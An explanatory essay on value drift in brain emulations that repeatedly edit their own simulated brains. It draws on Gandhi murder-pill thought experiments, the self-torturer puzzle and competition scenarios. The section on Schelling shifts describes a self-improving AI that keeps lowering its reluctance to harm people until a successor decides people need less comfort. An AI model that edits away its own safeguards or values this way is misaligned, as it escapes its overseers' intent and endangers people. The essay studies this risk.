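# Repeated self-editing by brain emulations and the gradual drift of their values

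## What a self-editing emulation could change

A brain emulation is a software copy of a particular person's brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In the usual picture, a laboratory preserves and scans a brain, identifies its cells and their connections, and runs a model of the brain on a computer, so that the program thinks, remembers and wants things much as the person did. The program's state is data that anyone with access can change, including the emulation itself. The worry is that an emulation could make a long series of small changes to its own brain, approve of each one, and end up with values that its first version would have rejected. Because there is no human emulation to observe, claims about this rest on argument, formal models of idealised agents, or analogy with what people already do to themselves.

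*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

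In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared creating a brain emulation to porting software (moving a program to a new kind of machine), which a programmer can do without understanding the program. He argued that engineers would need good models of small parts such as synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and a record of how the parts connect, but would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. If he is right, it could be possible to change any number in the first emulations' brains even though nobody understood what most of the numbers do.

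As of late 2026, the most advanced brain emulations are incomplete models of the fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems described a simulated fly that finds food, grooms itself and eats in a virtual world. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds, while separate controllers that learned to imitate real flies handle the walking. Learning, hormonal change and plasticity (the alteration of connections by experience) are "largely missing". In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced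 a larger map in *A connectomics milestone*, covering a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The preprint on that map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), put the labour of proofreading at 44 person-years, and even then both ends of a connection could be tied to a proofread neuron only 40.1% of the time. After enthusiasts had the map "playing" video games, Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. None of this work bears directly on value drift, because a fly model that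 cannot learn is unsuitable for studying how values change.

People ask about the values of emulations mainly because of a proposal to use emulations to make very capable minds safely. Nobody knows how to write down human values for a machine built from scratch, but an emulation of a decent person would start with them. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, describes two versions of the plan. The first is to copy trusted people and run the copies fast during a dangerous period. The second is to augment a faithful emulation step by step until it is more capable than any human, in the hope that it stays aligned with human interests because it began as a human. This second version depends on the emulation's values surviving the enhancement. If they do not, the result is a powerful mind with unknown aims, and starting from a human has given no safety benefit.

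The memo argues against both versions. It says emulations will probably arrive after artificial general intelligence, so augmenting them would be competitive only if the rest of the world stopped improving other AI. It adds that small biochemical changes already alter personality, and that making someone much cleverer is a far larger intervention, whose effects may be harder to interpret than those of changing a system whose architecture the builders control. The timing argument looks strong, and emulations may well play no part in the arrival of superhuman AI. But timing does not affect whether a self-editing mind keeps its values, and that question applies to any emulation, whenever it arrives.

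### What running as software adds

A computer advances an emulation in small jumps of simulated time. Between jumps, the entire state of the brain is a list of numbers. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the state is typically well defined only at these points. Pausing an emulation means not taking the next jump. Saving the list produces a snapshot, an unmodified earlier state that someone can run again. Loading the list onto a second machine while the first keeps running produces a copy, and the two minds share a past but diverge from then on. Hanson had worked out most of this by 1994, including the idea of backups as a kind of near immortality for those who could pay.

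Snapshots of an emulation would be large, but storing them would cost little compared with running the emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) for the state of a human brain's synapses, and about $40,000 an hour for the roughly 20,000 AI chips needed to run one emulation. At the memo's price for cloud storage, keeping a snapshot for a month would cost $60,000 to $100,000, or about as much as two hours of running time. An emulation that could pay for its own running time could therefore also afford to store a fair number of its earlier selves.

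How fast emulations would run is less certain. Hanson imagined emulations in bodies 7 millimetres tall, with minds running some 260 times faster than ours. The memo's ceiling with present hardware is about five times human speed, because thousands of chips must synchronise at every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Anyone supervising ten subjective years of self-editing would have two calendar years to do it at the lower speed and a fortnight at the higher one.

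The other novelty is that an emulation can change its own brain directly. Linssen and Koene describe a brain model as a set of state variables (quantities that change from moment to moment), a set of parameters (quantities that stay fixed unless somebody alters them) and the rules that update the state over time. Experience changes only the state, and only through the rules. A self-edit, which is a change that an emulation deliberately makes to its own simulated brain, can alter the state, the parameters and the rules.

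### From drug levels to whole modules

The shallowest self-edits would imitate drugs. People already alter their brain chemistry with coffee and prescription drugs, and not only to change their mood. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists common antidepressants that change emotional processing and sedatives that impair memory formation. Genes also affect brain chemistry. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the COMT gene, which codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, where more dopamine is associated with better working memory. People can't change the variant they inherit, and a pill also affects other parts of the body. An emulation could raise simulated dopamine only in the prefrontal cortex, keep it raised for forty minutes, and then return it to its original level.

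An emulation can adjust only the settings that its makers built, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that today's models still mostly omit neuromodulation, the broad chemical signalling on which such drugs act. Lowering the dopamine again also doesn't fully reverse the change, because the emulation was learning while the level was up, and what it learned stays in its synapses. Undoing that learning would take a reset, which replaces the running emulation with a fresh copy of a snapshot and erases every memory formed since.

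Next comes the gain of a circuit: how strongly a group of neurons responds to a given input. With the gain up, the same insult produces more activity. The fly model on which Eon Systems built shows how simple the control can be. Mineault describes how its makers set the strength of every connection:

*w*ᵢⱼ = *g* × *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and *g* is a single constant for the entire brain, which the modellers fitted by trial and error. Giving one circuit its own *g* would make it possible to strengthen or weaken the connections in that circuit alone. The closest equivalent in people is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that pass current through a small region. Doctors can adjust the current afterward, but only where the electrodes sit. An emulation could adjust any circuit it could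 locate, without surgery, and try thirty settings in an afternoon. An emulation that wanted to be less anxious, or less troubled by guilt, would look to the circuits that assign reward, motivation and emotional weight. Raising or lowering a circuit's *g* by 2% is a small edit by most standards, but the emulation could repeat it the next day.

A deeper kind of edit would change individual synaptic weights, the strengths of single connections between neurons. People change theirs constantly by learning, but they cannot choose which ones. Someone who wants to stop craving cigarettes has to go months without smoking and hope that the craving fades. An emulation could write the new weights directly if it knew which ones to change, but a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and nobody has mapped them to cravings or convictions. Linssen and Koene note that researchers think synaptic connections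 physically store memories, so missing some during scanning could erase or distort parts of a person's past. Careless edits would carry the same danger.

Editing the learning rules that adjust synaptic weights might be easier than editing the weights themselves, since there are far fewer rules than synapses, and it could matter more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling appears robust, because patients who lose a lot of tissue can still think and speak. Its learning machinery appears delicate, because drugs, single gene variants and lost sleep all disturb it. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably stay coherent and gradually become someone recognisable with a somewhat different personality, much as a person might under years of medication. This argument relies on an analogy from pharmacology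 and concerns mistakes by the people who build the emulation, but it should apply equally to changes that the emulation makes on purpose. A self-edit to the learning rules could look harmless on every test run that day and still alter what the emulation cares about a year later.

The deepest self-edits would add or remove whole parts of the brain. People already use notebooks and phones, but these stay outside the skull, and surgeons sometimes remove brain tissue to treat disease, but the removal is permanent. An emulation could connect a new module directly to its neurons, or disconnect a region for a week and then reconnect it. At $40,000 an hour, an emulation would also have a strong financial reason to replace an expensive region of its brain with a small neural network trained to give the same responses. The memo's guess is that such a replacement could reproduce the next few seconds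 of behaviour at a tolerable price. It is much more doubtful that it would also reproduce how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years, and testing this would require running the original for that long as well.

### How self-edits differ from learning and ageing

People's values change without any editing, for example when they have children, lose a war or get old. An emulation would go on learning too, so a change in its values would not by itself show that it had made any edits.

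A self-edit is a change that an emulation chooses to make directly to its own brain. Reading a persuasive book is ordinary learning, but doubling the rate at which its synapses change before reading is a self-edit, and the emulation will then probably learn more from the book than the book warrants. A human who takes a pill to alter a mood is doing something close to self-editing. The main differences are practical, since the pill is imprecise, the body clears it, and finding out what it does takes weeks. Ordinary learning is slower still, and much of it happens in front of friends and colleagues who may object. Self-editing removes most of these obstacles. It also changes the mind that will choose the next edit, although education does that too.

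An emulation might change with age even if it never edits itself. It need not inherit the decay of cells, but Hanson thought that after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or become less able to learn. To show that self-editing had changed an emulation's values, an investigator would therefore have to compare it with a copy that had lived as long without editing itself. Such a comparison has never been possible for human beings, but it would be for emulations because software can be copied.

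### Values, endorsement and value drift

A mind's values are the things it wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. A rough test is to change the mind's beliefs about the facts and see which concerns stay the same. Suppose a woman gives up meat after learning how farms treat pigs. Her values haven't changed, since she cared about suffering all along. But if she adjusts a circuit and stops minding the suffering, her values have changed, even if she still avoids meat out of habit.

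The test would work less well on a brain than it does in theory, because it assumes that beliefs and values can be cleanly separated, and no one has found a place in the human brain that stores values without beliefs. An emulation about to edit itself could be unsure whether the edit would affect its values at all. This is part of the problem with enhancing a mind without a theory of what its values consist of.

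An endorsed step is a self-edit that the version of the emulation making it approves of, given what that version knows at the time. Approval afterwards is much weaker evidence that the edit was a good idea, because the edited version judges the result with whatever values the edit left it, and may even have lost the capacity to regret the edit.

Value drift is a cumulative change, for better or worse, in what a mind ultimately cares about. Someone raised to accept slavery who comes to abhor it over many years has drifted, and few people would want to undo that change.

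An emulation that edits itself repeatedly produces a series of versions, from the original *V*₀ to *V*₁ after one edit and eventually *V*ₙ. If every step is an endorsed step, *V*₀ approved the change that produced *V*₁, *V*₁ approved the change that produced *V*₂, and so on. But *V*₀ may not approve of *V*ₙ, and may never have been asked. Any version can refuse a single edit that would plainly wreck its values, as the pacifist Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, but in a long series of small edits, no version gets to decide on the whole change.

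## The murder pill and the chain of small edits

The murder pill comes from a reassuring argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to do so, and that a powerful AI would therefore not inevitably rewrite its own code to escape its makers' constraints, as some people thought. He would refuse a pill that he knew would make him enjoy murder, because he now wants other people to stay alive.

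By 2010 the thought experiment was about Gandhi. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, erratio (2010), a contributor to the discussion site Less Wrong, imagined a pill that would make murder seem fine to him and leave his other values alone. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why he refuses it. Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he predicts that after taking it he would want to kill people and would kill some. He judges that outcome terrible by his current values. His later self would be content, but that gives him no reason to take the pill, because he wants people to live and has no interest in pleasing a future murderer.

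Gandhi refuses the pill only if he knows what it does and has no stronger reason to take it. Wei Dai, commenting on Kevin's *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism* (2010), pointed out that a large enough payment could make a change of values worthwhile by the agent's own present standards. A payment that saved far more lives than he would go on to take might be enough for Gandhi. Revenge could also be a reason. A commenter on erratio's post brought up Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic", in which a pacifist's partner has died in a bank robbery. He buys an illegal product that makes him believe human life has no value, so that he can bring himself to kill the robber. The effect is temporary, but at the end of the story he means to buy a permanent version.

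The same post describes Charlie, who is so depressed that he believes life is meaningless and will never get better. If someone offered him a permanent cure with no side effects, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want his future self to live under what he now considers a delusion. Charlie's reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, yet most people would want Gandhi to refuse his pill and Charlie to take the cure. So the argument shows why a mind would protect its values, but not that those values are worth protecting.

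### Paying Gandhi by the pill

Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, divided the pill into small doses. His Gandhi refuses to become a murderer for a million dollars. Someone then offers him the same sum for a weaker pill that removes 1% of his reluctance to murder. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very peaceful, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

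On sober reflection the original Gandhi might settle on five pills and five million dollars, because he is sure that at 95% of his old pacifism he would still behave like a pacifist. But he will not be the one who decides about the sixth pill. The Gandhi at 95% will decide, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so a fall to 90% doesn't strike him as a disaster. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi is comfortable with a Gandhi 5 points more murderous than himself, but no more than that. The original then aims for 95, the Gandhi at 95 aims for 90, and after a hundred pills there is a very rich man killing everyone he meets. Every pill was an endorsed step. (As one commenter noted, each pill has to remove one percentage point of the original reluctance. If it removed 1% of whatever was left, a hundred pills would leave Gandhi with 37% of his reluctance and no number of pills would bring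 him to zero.)

Each pill changes both how reluctant Gandhi is to kill and how much further he is willing to let that reluctance fall. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work this way whenever changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He guesses that the Catholic Church holds on to old practices because giving one up might weaken the respect for tradition that protects the rest.

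If the pills lowered Gandhi's reluctance and left his standard alone, every later Gandhi would agree with the first that 95 was the limit, and the Gandhi at 95 would refuse the sixth pill. There are also cases in between. Let *r* be the number of points by which Gandhi's limit falls for each point that he falls himself. The original Gandhi's limit is 5 points down. After a fall of *d* points, the limit is 5 + *r* × *d* points below where he started, and he stops when he has reached it, which happens at

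*d* = 5 / (1 − *r*)

He loses 10 points in all if *r* is 0.5, 25 if it is 0.8, and 50 if it is 0.9. In Alexander's story, *r* is 1, so the formula gives no stopping point and Gandhi slides to the bottom. A complete slide therefore requires the standard to follow the values down almost point for point. The thought experiment assumes this without evidence, and nobody has measured *r* for any real change to a brain.

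The risk of value drift probably differs a good deal from one edit to another. An emulation that made itself slightly less shy would have no obvious reason to care less about its honesty. Turning down guilt looks more dangerous, because guilt is part of what would make the emulation hesitate to turn it down again. If the emulation cut the gain of the circuits responsible for guilt by 2% of its current value each day, the gain would fall below half its original value in 35 days.

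Alexander also gives an everyday example. He sits down to play the computer game *Civilization*, meaning to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem very attractive and ten minutes of lost sleep seem trivial, so he decides to stop at 12:10. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. Here the passing of time plays the role of the pills, because he always gives too much weight to the next few minutes. Unlike the Gandhi at the bottom of the slope, who regrets nothing, the tired player regrets the night in the morning and can plan to avoid another, because his long-term values are intact.

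### Schelling shifts

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) replaced Gandhi with a program that improves itself and called the mistake a "Schelling shift". An agent makes this mistake when it fails to foresee that changing a parameter will make a later version of itself more willing to change that parameter further. The name comes from "Schelling point", an option that stands out enough that separate parties settle on it without negotiating.

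The agent in the post's example wants to make decisions faster. It spends a lot of time checking all the ways a decision might hurt people, and it would spend less if it were less reluctant to hurt them. It doesn't know how far it can safely lower this reluctance, but it is entirely confident that at 95% of the present level it would still never hurt anyone, so it makes that change. The next version makes the same judgement about itself and lowers its reluctance to 95% of its own level, which is 90.25% of the original. If this continues, the reluctance after *n* rounds is 0.95ⁿ of the original, or about 49% after 14 rounds and 10% after 45. This is the case *r* = 0.95 in the formula above, and the reluctance approaches zero but never reaches it. Alexander's Gandhi, falling 5 points a round, would be at 30 after 14 rounds and at zero after 20.

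*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* explains why an agent clever enough to redesign itself might miss something so simple. The agent would have to know how its willingness to alter a parameter depends on the parameter's current value, and to know this about a successor more intelligent than itself. The effect may also arrive late. In one of the post's examples, an early version becomes very slightly less reluctant to cause people discomfort. Tests of its behaviour would have found nothing wrong, and nothing further happens for a great many versions. Then a vastly more intelligent successor, considering how to improve the utopia it has built, concludes, partly because of that old edit, that people would be better off with less comfort.

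One commenter on the 2018 post objected that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so the problem would mostly solve itself. The author agreed that an aligned AI would want this, but thought that one near human level could still wrongly believe a small change was safe. The author added that people find it very hard to predict how slightly changing one of their values would affect their later judgement of that value. A newly made emulation would have the same difficulty.

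### A Gandhi who looks ahead

Neither post works out what would happen if every version could predict the choices of later versions. A small calculation, not taken from either post, gives an answer for one idealised case.

Suppose Gandhi's reluctance to kill is measured on a scale from 100 down to 0, and each pill he takes lowers it by one level and earns him a million dollars. At every level, he wants as much money as possible, but he would rather stop there than end up more than 5 levels lower.

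A short-sighted Gandhi considers only the next pill. He swallows it because it takes him down one level, which is well within his tolerance. Every later Gandhi does the same until the level reaches 0.

A Gandhi who can foresee his successors' choices has to reason upward from level 0, where no pills are left. The Gandhi at level 1 takes the last pill because he can accept ending one level down. The Gandhi at level 2 knows that the Gandhi at level 1 will take the last pill, so taking one pill means ending at 0, two levels down. He can accept that too. The same reasoning holds up to level 5, where Gandhi accepts a drop of 5 levels. At level 6, taking a pill would lead to level 5 and then all the way to 0. The Gandhi there cannot accept a drop of 6 levels, so he refuses, and the series stops at 6.

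That refusal lets the Gandhis at levels 7 to 11 take pills safely, because they know that the series will end at 6. The Gandhi at level 12 also refuses, since a pill would take him to 11 and the series would then continue to 6. The pattern repeats, with stopping points at every multiple of 6 from 0 to 96.

The original Gandhi, at level 100, therefore takes four pills, collects four million dollars and stops. He needs no oath, because the Gandhi at 96 knows that a fifth pill would lead to 90 and refuses it. Four pills is only one fewer than the original would have chosen if he could have decided for all his later selves.

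The result depends on exactly where the slope ends. If there is one more level, −1, at which Gandhi mildly enjoys killing, all the stopping points move down by one and the original Gandhi takes five pills. If there is also a level −2, he takes none.

| Lowest level | Highest stopping points | Pills the original Gandhi takes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 and 96 | 4 | $4 million |
| −1 | 89 and 95 | 5 | $5 million |
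| −2 | 94 and 100 | 0 | nothing |

The number of pills he takes is the remainder when the total number of pills on the slope is divided by 6. Other distant facts matter just as much. If every Gandhi tolerated a fall of 4 levels instead of 5, the stopping points would come at every fifth level, including 100, and the original would refuse the first pill. If the Gandhi at level 3 refused all further pills, the stopping points above him would be 9, 15 and so on up to 99, and the original would take exactly one. So to decide about his first pill, the original would have to know whether a near-murderous Gandhi 97 pills away, who will probably never exist, would refuse more pills.

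With foresight, the original Gandhi ends no more than 5 levels below his starting point, wherever the bottom is, provided that every version reasons correctly from correct information. But a single mistake can take him further. If the Gandhi at 96 wrongly believes that the slope ends at −1, he expects the series to stop at 95 and takes the pill. The Gandhi at 95 doesn't share this mistaken belief and continues to 90, 10 levels below the original.

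A slope with no bottom is worse in one respect, because the reasoning has nowhere to start. Six different sets of stopping points are consistent with what the Gandhis want, and their preferences don't favor any one set. They could stop at 96, 90, 84 and so on, at 95, 89, 83 and so on, or at the levels in any of the other four sets. An oath to stop at a particular level could settle the matter if later Gandhis kept it.

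An emulation would be in a harder position than any of these Gandhis because it would not know what the most extreme version of itself would be like, or how tolerant the versions in between would be. Its edits also would not lie along a single line with numbered levels, since a change meant to improve its concentration might also affect its patience or its sympathy for other people. The calculation supports the claim that a series of idealised agents can stop itself by foresight alone, but a real mind would not have the information needed to use the same method.

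### Treating the first pill as the whole slope

A commenter on Alexander's post proposed a simpler solution. Gandhi can foresee that the Gandhi at 95 percent will make the same kind of trade he did, and so will the Gandhi at 90 percent. Taking the first pill is then the same as deciding to go all the way down, so he should refuse it. People give much the same advice to a policeman asked to break the rules just once, or to an alcoholic considering a single drink.

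The commenter drew on timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Another commenter thought the theory was unnecessary because taking the pills directly causes the later Gandhi to want more. The two explanations differ in how well Gandhi must be able to predict himself.

If the link is only causal, the reply is a forecast about Gandhi's successors, which is good if they are short-sighted but fails if they all accept the reply themselves. A Gandhi who had slipped to 99 would then refuse the next pill, so the first pill would lower the original by only one level and he could safely take it. But if every Gandhi reasoned this way and took his pill, they would eventually reach the bottom, and the original should have refused. The same advice therefore cannot be right for every Gandhi on a long slope. Some have to stop while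 others continue, and working out which ones means facing the problem of where the slope ends again.

This circle does not arise on the timeless reading, because the original cannot take his pill while his successors refuse theirs. They all reason alike, so either all of them take the pill or all of them refuse, and he prefers that all refuse. But this assumes that the pills leave the relevant part of his reasoning unchanged, even though they change the person who chooses. In the worked example, the Gandhi at level 3 has no reason to refuse anything, since even the bottom is within his tolerance. And if the original could settle what all the later versions would do, he would prefer five pills in total, for five million dollars, to a blanket refusal, but the Gandhi at 95 would then want to settle on five more.

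A more modest form of the reply does hold up. Even if Gandhi can't predict where the series would end, he may still think it has some chance of ending very badly. Suppose that a million dollars given to charity would save 200 lives, and that a Gandhi at the bottom of the slope would kill 10,000 people. If nothing else is at stake, he should refuse the first pill whenever he thinks the chance of sliding all the way is more than 2%. He doesn't need to count levels or share a decision with anyone to reach this conclusion.

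But he needs some basis for that estimate. An alcoholic who has relapsed four times after a single drink has good evidence about what another drink would do, but an emulation considering a kind of edit that no mind has ever made would have no such history, and its estimate could be too high or too low.

Refusing also has drawbacks. Alexander found it odd to say that Gandhi shouldn't take even one pill, because a Gandhi at 99% might act almost exactly like the original and would be a million dollars richer. An emulation could lose more by refusing. If Charlie were an emulation who wanted to recover from his depression, he might prefer to make small adjustments, checking after each one that he was still himself. A rule against making even the first adjustment would leave him depressed, and his values could still change through ordinary learning.

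## Drift from error, vagueness and competition

Gandhi ends up taking every pill only because each one also loosens his standard for taking the next. An emulation could apply the same standard to every edit and still end up with values far from its original ones. It might mispredict what its edits would do, or find no single edit significant enough to refuse. Less careful emulations might also outcompete it.

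### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose an emulation edits itself to concentrate better, and the edit also slightly changes how much it cares about its friends. The emulation didn't intend this second change and doesn't notice it. Over many edits, the damage from such mistakes depends mostly on whether they tend to shift its values in the same direction.

If an emulation makes 1,000 edits to itself, and each randomly raises or lowers the strength of one concern by about 0.1%, most of the errors cancel out. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of edits, so here it is √1,000 × 0.1%, or about 3%. If every edit instead lowers the concern by 0.1%, nothing cancels, and the emulation keeps 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ of the original strength, or about 37%.

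Real errors would probably be partly random and partly biased, and a small bias is hard to detect. If the random part is still 0.1% per edit but there is also an average loss of 0.01%, each contributes about 1% after 100 edits. Even an investigator who could measure the concern perfectly would have to wait about 400 edits for the accumulated loss (4%) to reach twice the typical random spread (2%). After 10,000 edits, the bias would have removed almost two thirds of the concern's original strength.

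The following argument gives some reason to expect bias, though it is not evidence. An emulation would choose edits for their benefits and test them on things it could measure, such as speed and accuracy. An edit that made it work longer by dulling its interest in its friends would pass, while one that strengthened that interest but cut its output would probably fail, so the edits it kept would tend to weaken friendship. Testing edits one at a time might not be enough either. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) points out that enhancing mental capacities or adding new ones could have combined effects that nobody can fully predict.

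Even unbiased error carries some risk for a mind that cares about many things. If 100 separate concerns each wandered at random through 1,000 edits, the one that moved furthest would typically have moved by 8 or 9%, and nothing would bring it back. A healthy person who gets too hot sweats and cools down, but a version of the emulation that has come to care a little less about its friends has no such mechanism, and its present values give it no reason to want the old level back.

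Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to Less Wrong, made that last point while arguing that emulations face a dilemma. An emulation can't hold its values constant without knowing what they are, and nobody has a theory of human values. It can keep its edits so minor that it barely improves, or it can improve and let its values drift. The drift might stop once the emulation was wise enough to see the problem and protect the values it had, but by then they would no longer be those of the human it came from.

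The dilemma is less strict than it sounds. An emulation could get more done without any edits, by running faster or working alongside copies of itself. Some edits, such as one that enlarged its working memory, might hardly affect its values. Nesov's argument shows that nobody could be confident of this in advance, but not that it is false. Critics in the same discussion objected that people are happy for many of their preferences to change, and that careful editing might bring someone closer to what they care about most. Nesov replied that a person's values, in the relevant sense, already include views about how those values should develop, so a welcome change is no loss. This part of the dispute is largely about what "values" means. The rest depends on how much useful edits would change an emulation's values, which nobody has estimated.

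### Steps too small to refuse

A better theory of values would reduce these errors, but a mind can also go wrong by small steps when it knows what each step does. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. In the 1994 reprint, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, so close together that the man can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Before each decision he can try out any setting, so he knows how bad the high ones are.

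Every week, $10,000 seems well worth an increase he can't feel. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. His standard hasn't changed, since he dislikes pain as much at the end as he did at the start.

An emulation might want to remain recognisably the person it was copied from, but also consider a series of edits that would each make it slightly more productive and slightly less sentimental. A thousand of these edits could make it unrecognisable, even though no single one could. Its position is in one way worse than the self-torturer's, because he ends up in pain and knows that something has gone wrong, while the emulation may not.

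Philosophers disagree about where the self-torturer makes his mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that he need not make one at any particular step. They compare avoiding a painful life to writing a book, which is a vague project because no exact amount of work completes it. An author can read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon and still finish the book, unless he does so at every opportunity. He must work often enough to finish, and he may rationally work at a given moment even when reading would be more pleasant and an hour's work would make no difference. In the same way, the self-torturer must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, but he may stop at any of many points. If he never does, the whole series is irrational although no step in it was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

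They also describe an amnesiac who faces the same choices but forgets each one and never expects another. He seems reasonable at every step, but he ends up in the same agony. An emulation that compared each edit only with the previous day's version of itself would be in a similar position. To do better, it would have to remember what it was like at the start and consider how many more edits were likely to follow.

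Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the orthodox view that a rational agent takes the best option at each step. Elson treats the puzzle as a form of the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but at some point it must, or five grains would be a heap. Likewise, there is some setting at which another $10,000 stops being worth the extra pain, even if nobody can tell which. In one of Elson's models, each payment brings 5 units of benefit and the pain grows by about a third with each setting. On those figures, the best place to stop is setting 10, and from setting 16 onward the man is worse off than he was at 0. But if he didn't know the figures, he would notice nothing special about setting 10.

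Tenenbaum and Raffman have another case that is harder for the orthodox view. In it, the harm from smoking doesn't build up, and each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, so a theory that judges each choice separately allows smoking always or never, but not smoking a few and then quitting. Self-edits could be like this. If each had one chance in 1,000 of wrecking something the emulation valued, 1,000 edits would carry a 63% chance of at least one such loss. A defender of orthodoxy could answer that an emulation horrified by the 63% must have given too little weight to the risk of a single edit.

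If Elson is right, a perfect inspector who checked edits one at a time would eventually find one to reject, whereas if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the inspector could correctly approve every edit in a ruinous series. A real inspector would probably miss the problem in either case, so there is reason under both views to check the total change as well.

Real decisions also influence one another. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) studied how one political or legal decision can make other people more likely to take a later one. He left aside people who fear their own future choices, though he thought parts of his framework might apply to them. Those parts seem to suit an emulation, because its later versions are in some ways like other people.

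Volokh's example is a law requiring gun owners to register their guns, which might lead to confiscation in several ways. Busy people may ignore registration because it is a small change, and then ignore further small changes until they add up to a large one. An emulation that made several tiny edits a day would be just as tempted to leave each one unexamined. Registration also makes confiscation easier, because the government then knows which houses have guns. Similarly, once an emulation had located the circuits behind its guilt in order to treat an obsessive worry, it could easily alter them again.

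Gun registration may also change attitudes, by leading people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants and can withdraw. Similarly, an emulation that had edited its emotions once might conclude that emotions are something one edits. Its standard for judging edits would then have changed through ordinary reasoning about its own past, even if the edit never touched the circuits it used to judge.

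A single mind can start down such a slope without any politics. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, give the example of Robinson Crusoe, who might go from accepting the virtue of relaxation to accepting the vice of laziness because he decides by analogy with his past choices. If he is committed to treating like cases alike, and can find no relevant difference between today's rest and yesterday's, he has no consistent reason to refuse today's. Similarly, an emulation that had approved 40 edits would need a reason to reject the 41st that didn't also count against the 40th. The total number of edits could be such a reason, if the emulation had decided beforehand that the total mattered.

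### Rivals that accept the edits

An emulation that avoided all these mistakes might still lose out to others that edited themselves more freely. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, emulations can buy and sell the use of separate mental modules. They hire one company to do their arithmetic, then another to put their thoughts into words, and eventually use an executive module that reads their goals and runs their lives. Emulations that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The result could be a rich and inventive economy in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up play, love and art because endless dull work is more productive.

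This process changes the population even if no individual's values change. If emulations that accept productive edits start out as 1% of the population, and their numbers grow 1% faster each week than those of emulations that refuse, they will make up half the population in about nine years. Competition can also turn unbiased errors into a biased result. Suppose random side effects make some emulations more devoted to their friends and others less so. If the less devoted ones get more work done and can afford more copies, average devotion falls.

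Bostrom notes that groups which expect to be outcompeted might also cut back on the activities they value before any rival has overtaken them.

Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. He allows that roughly humanlike minds might turn out to be the most efficient, and that emulations that refused to edit themselves might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank. He would still count that shrinking share as a disaster, because the lost resources could have been put to better use. If other kinds of AI arrive first, emulations might lose to them whether or not they edited themselves.

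Robin Hanson regards changing values as the normal condition of a civilisation. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that new attitudes come less from moral progress than people think, and more from adapting to new situations. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says that human cultures are already drifting because the selection that used to remove harmful norms has weakened, and that falling fertility appears to be one consequence. He expects selection among digital minds to be much stronger. They could multiply faster than their economy could grow, so without regulation their wages would soon fall to subsistence level. He concludes that people should let digital minds change their values in roughly the same ways, and to roughly the same degree, as humans would have without them, even if the changes come much sooner.

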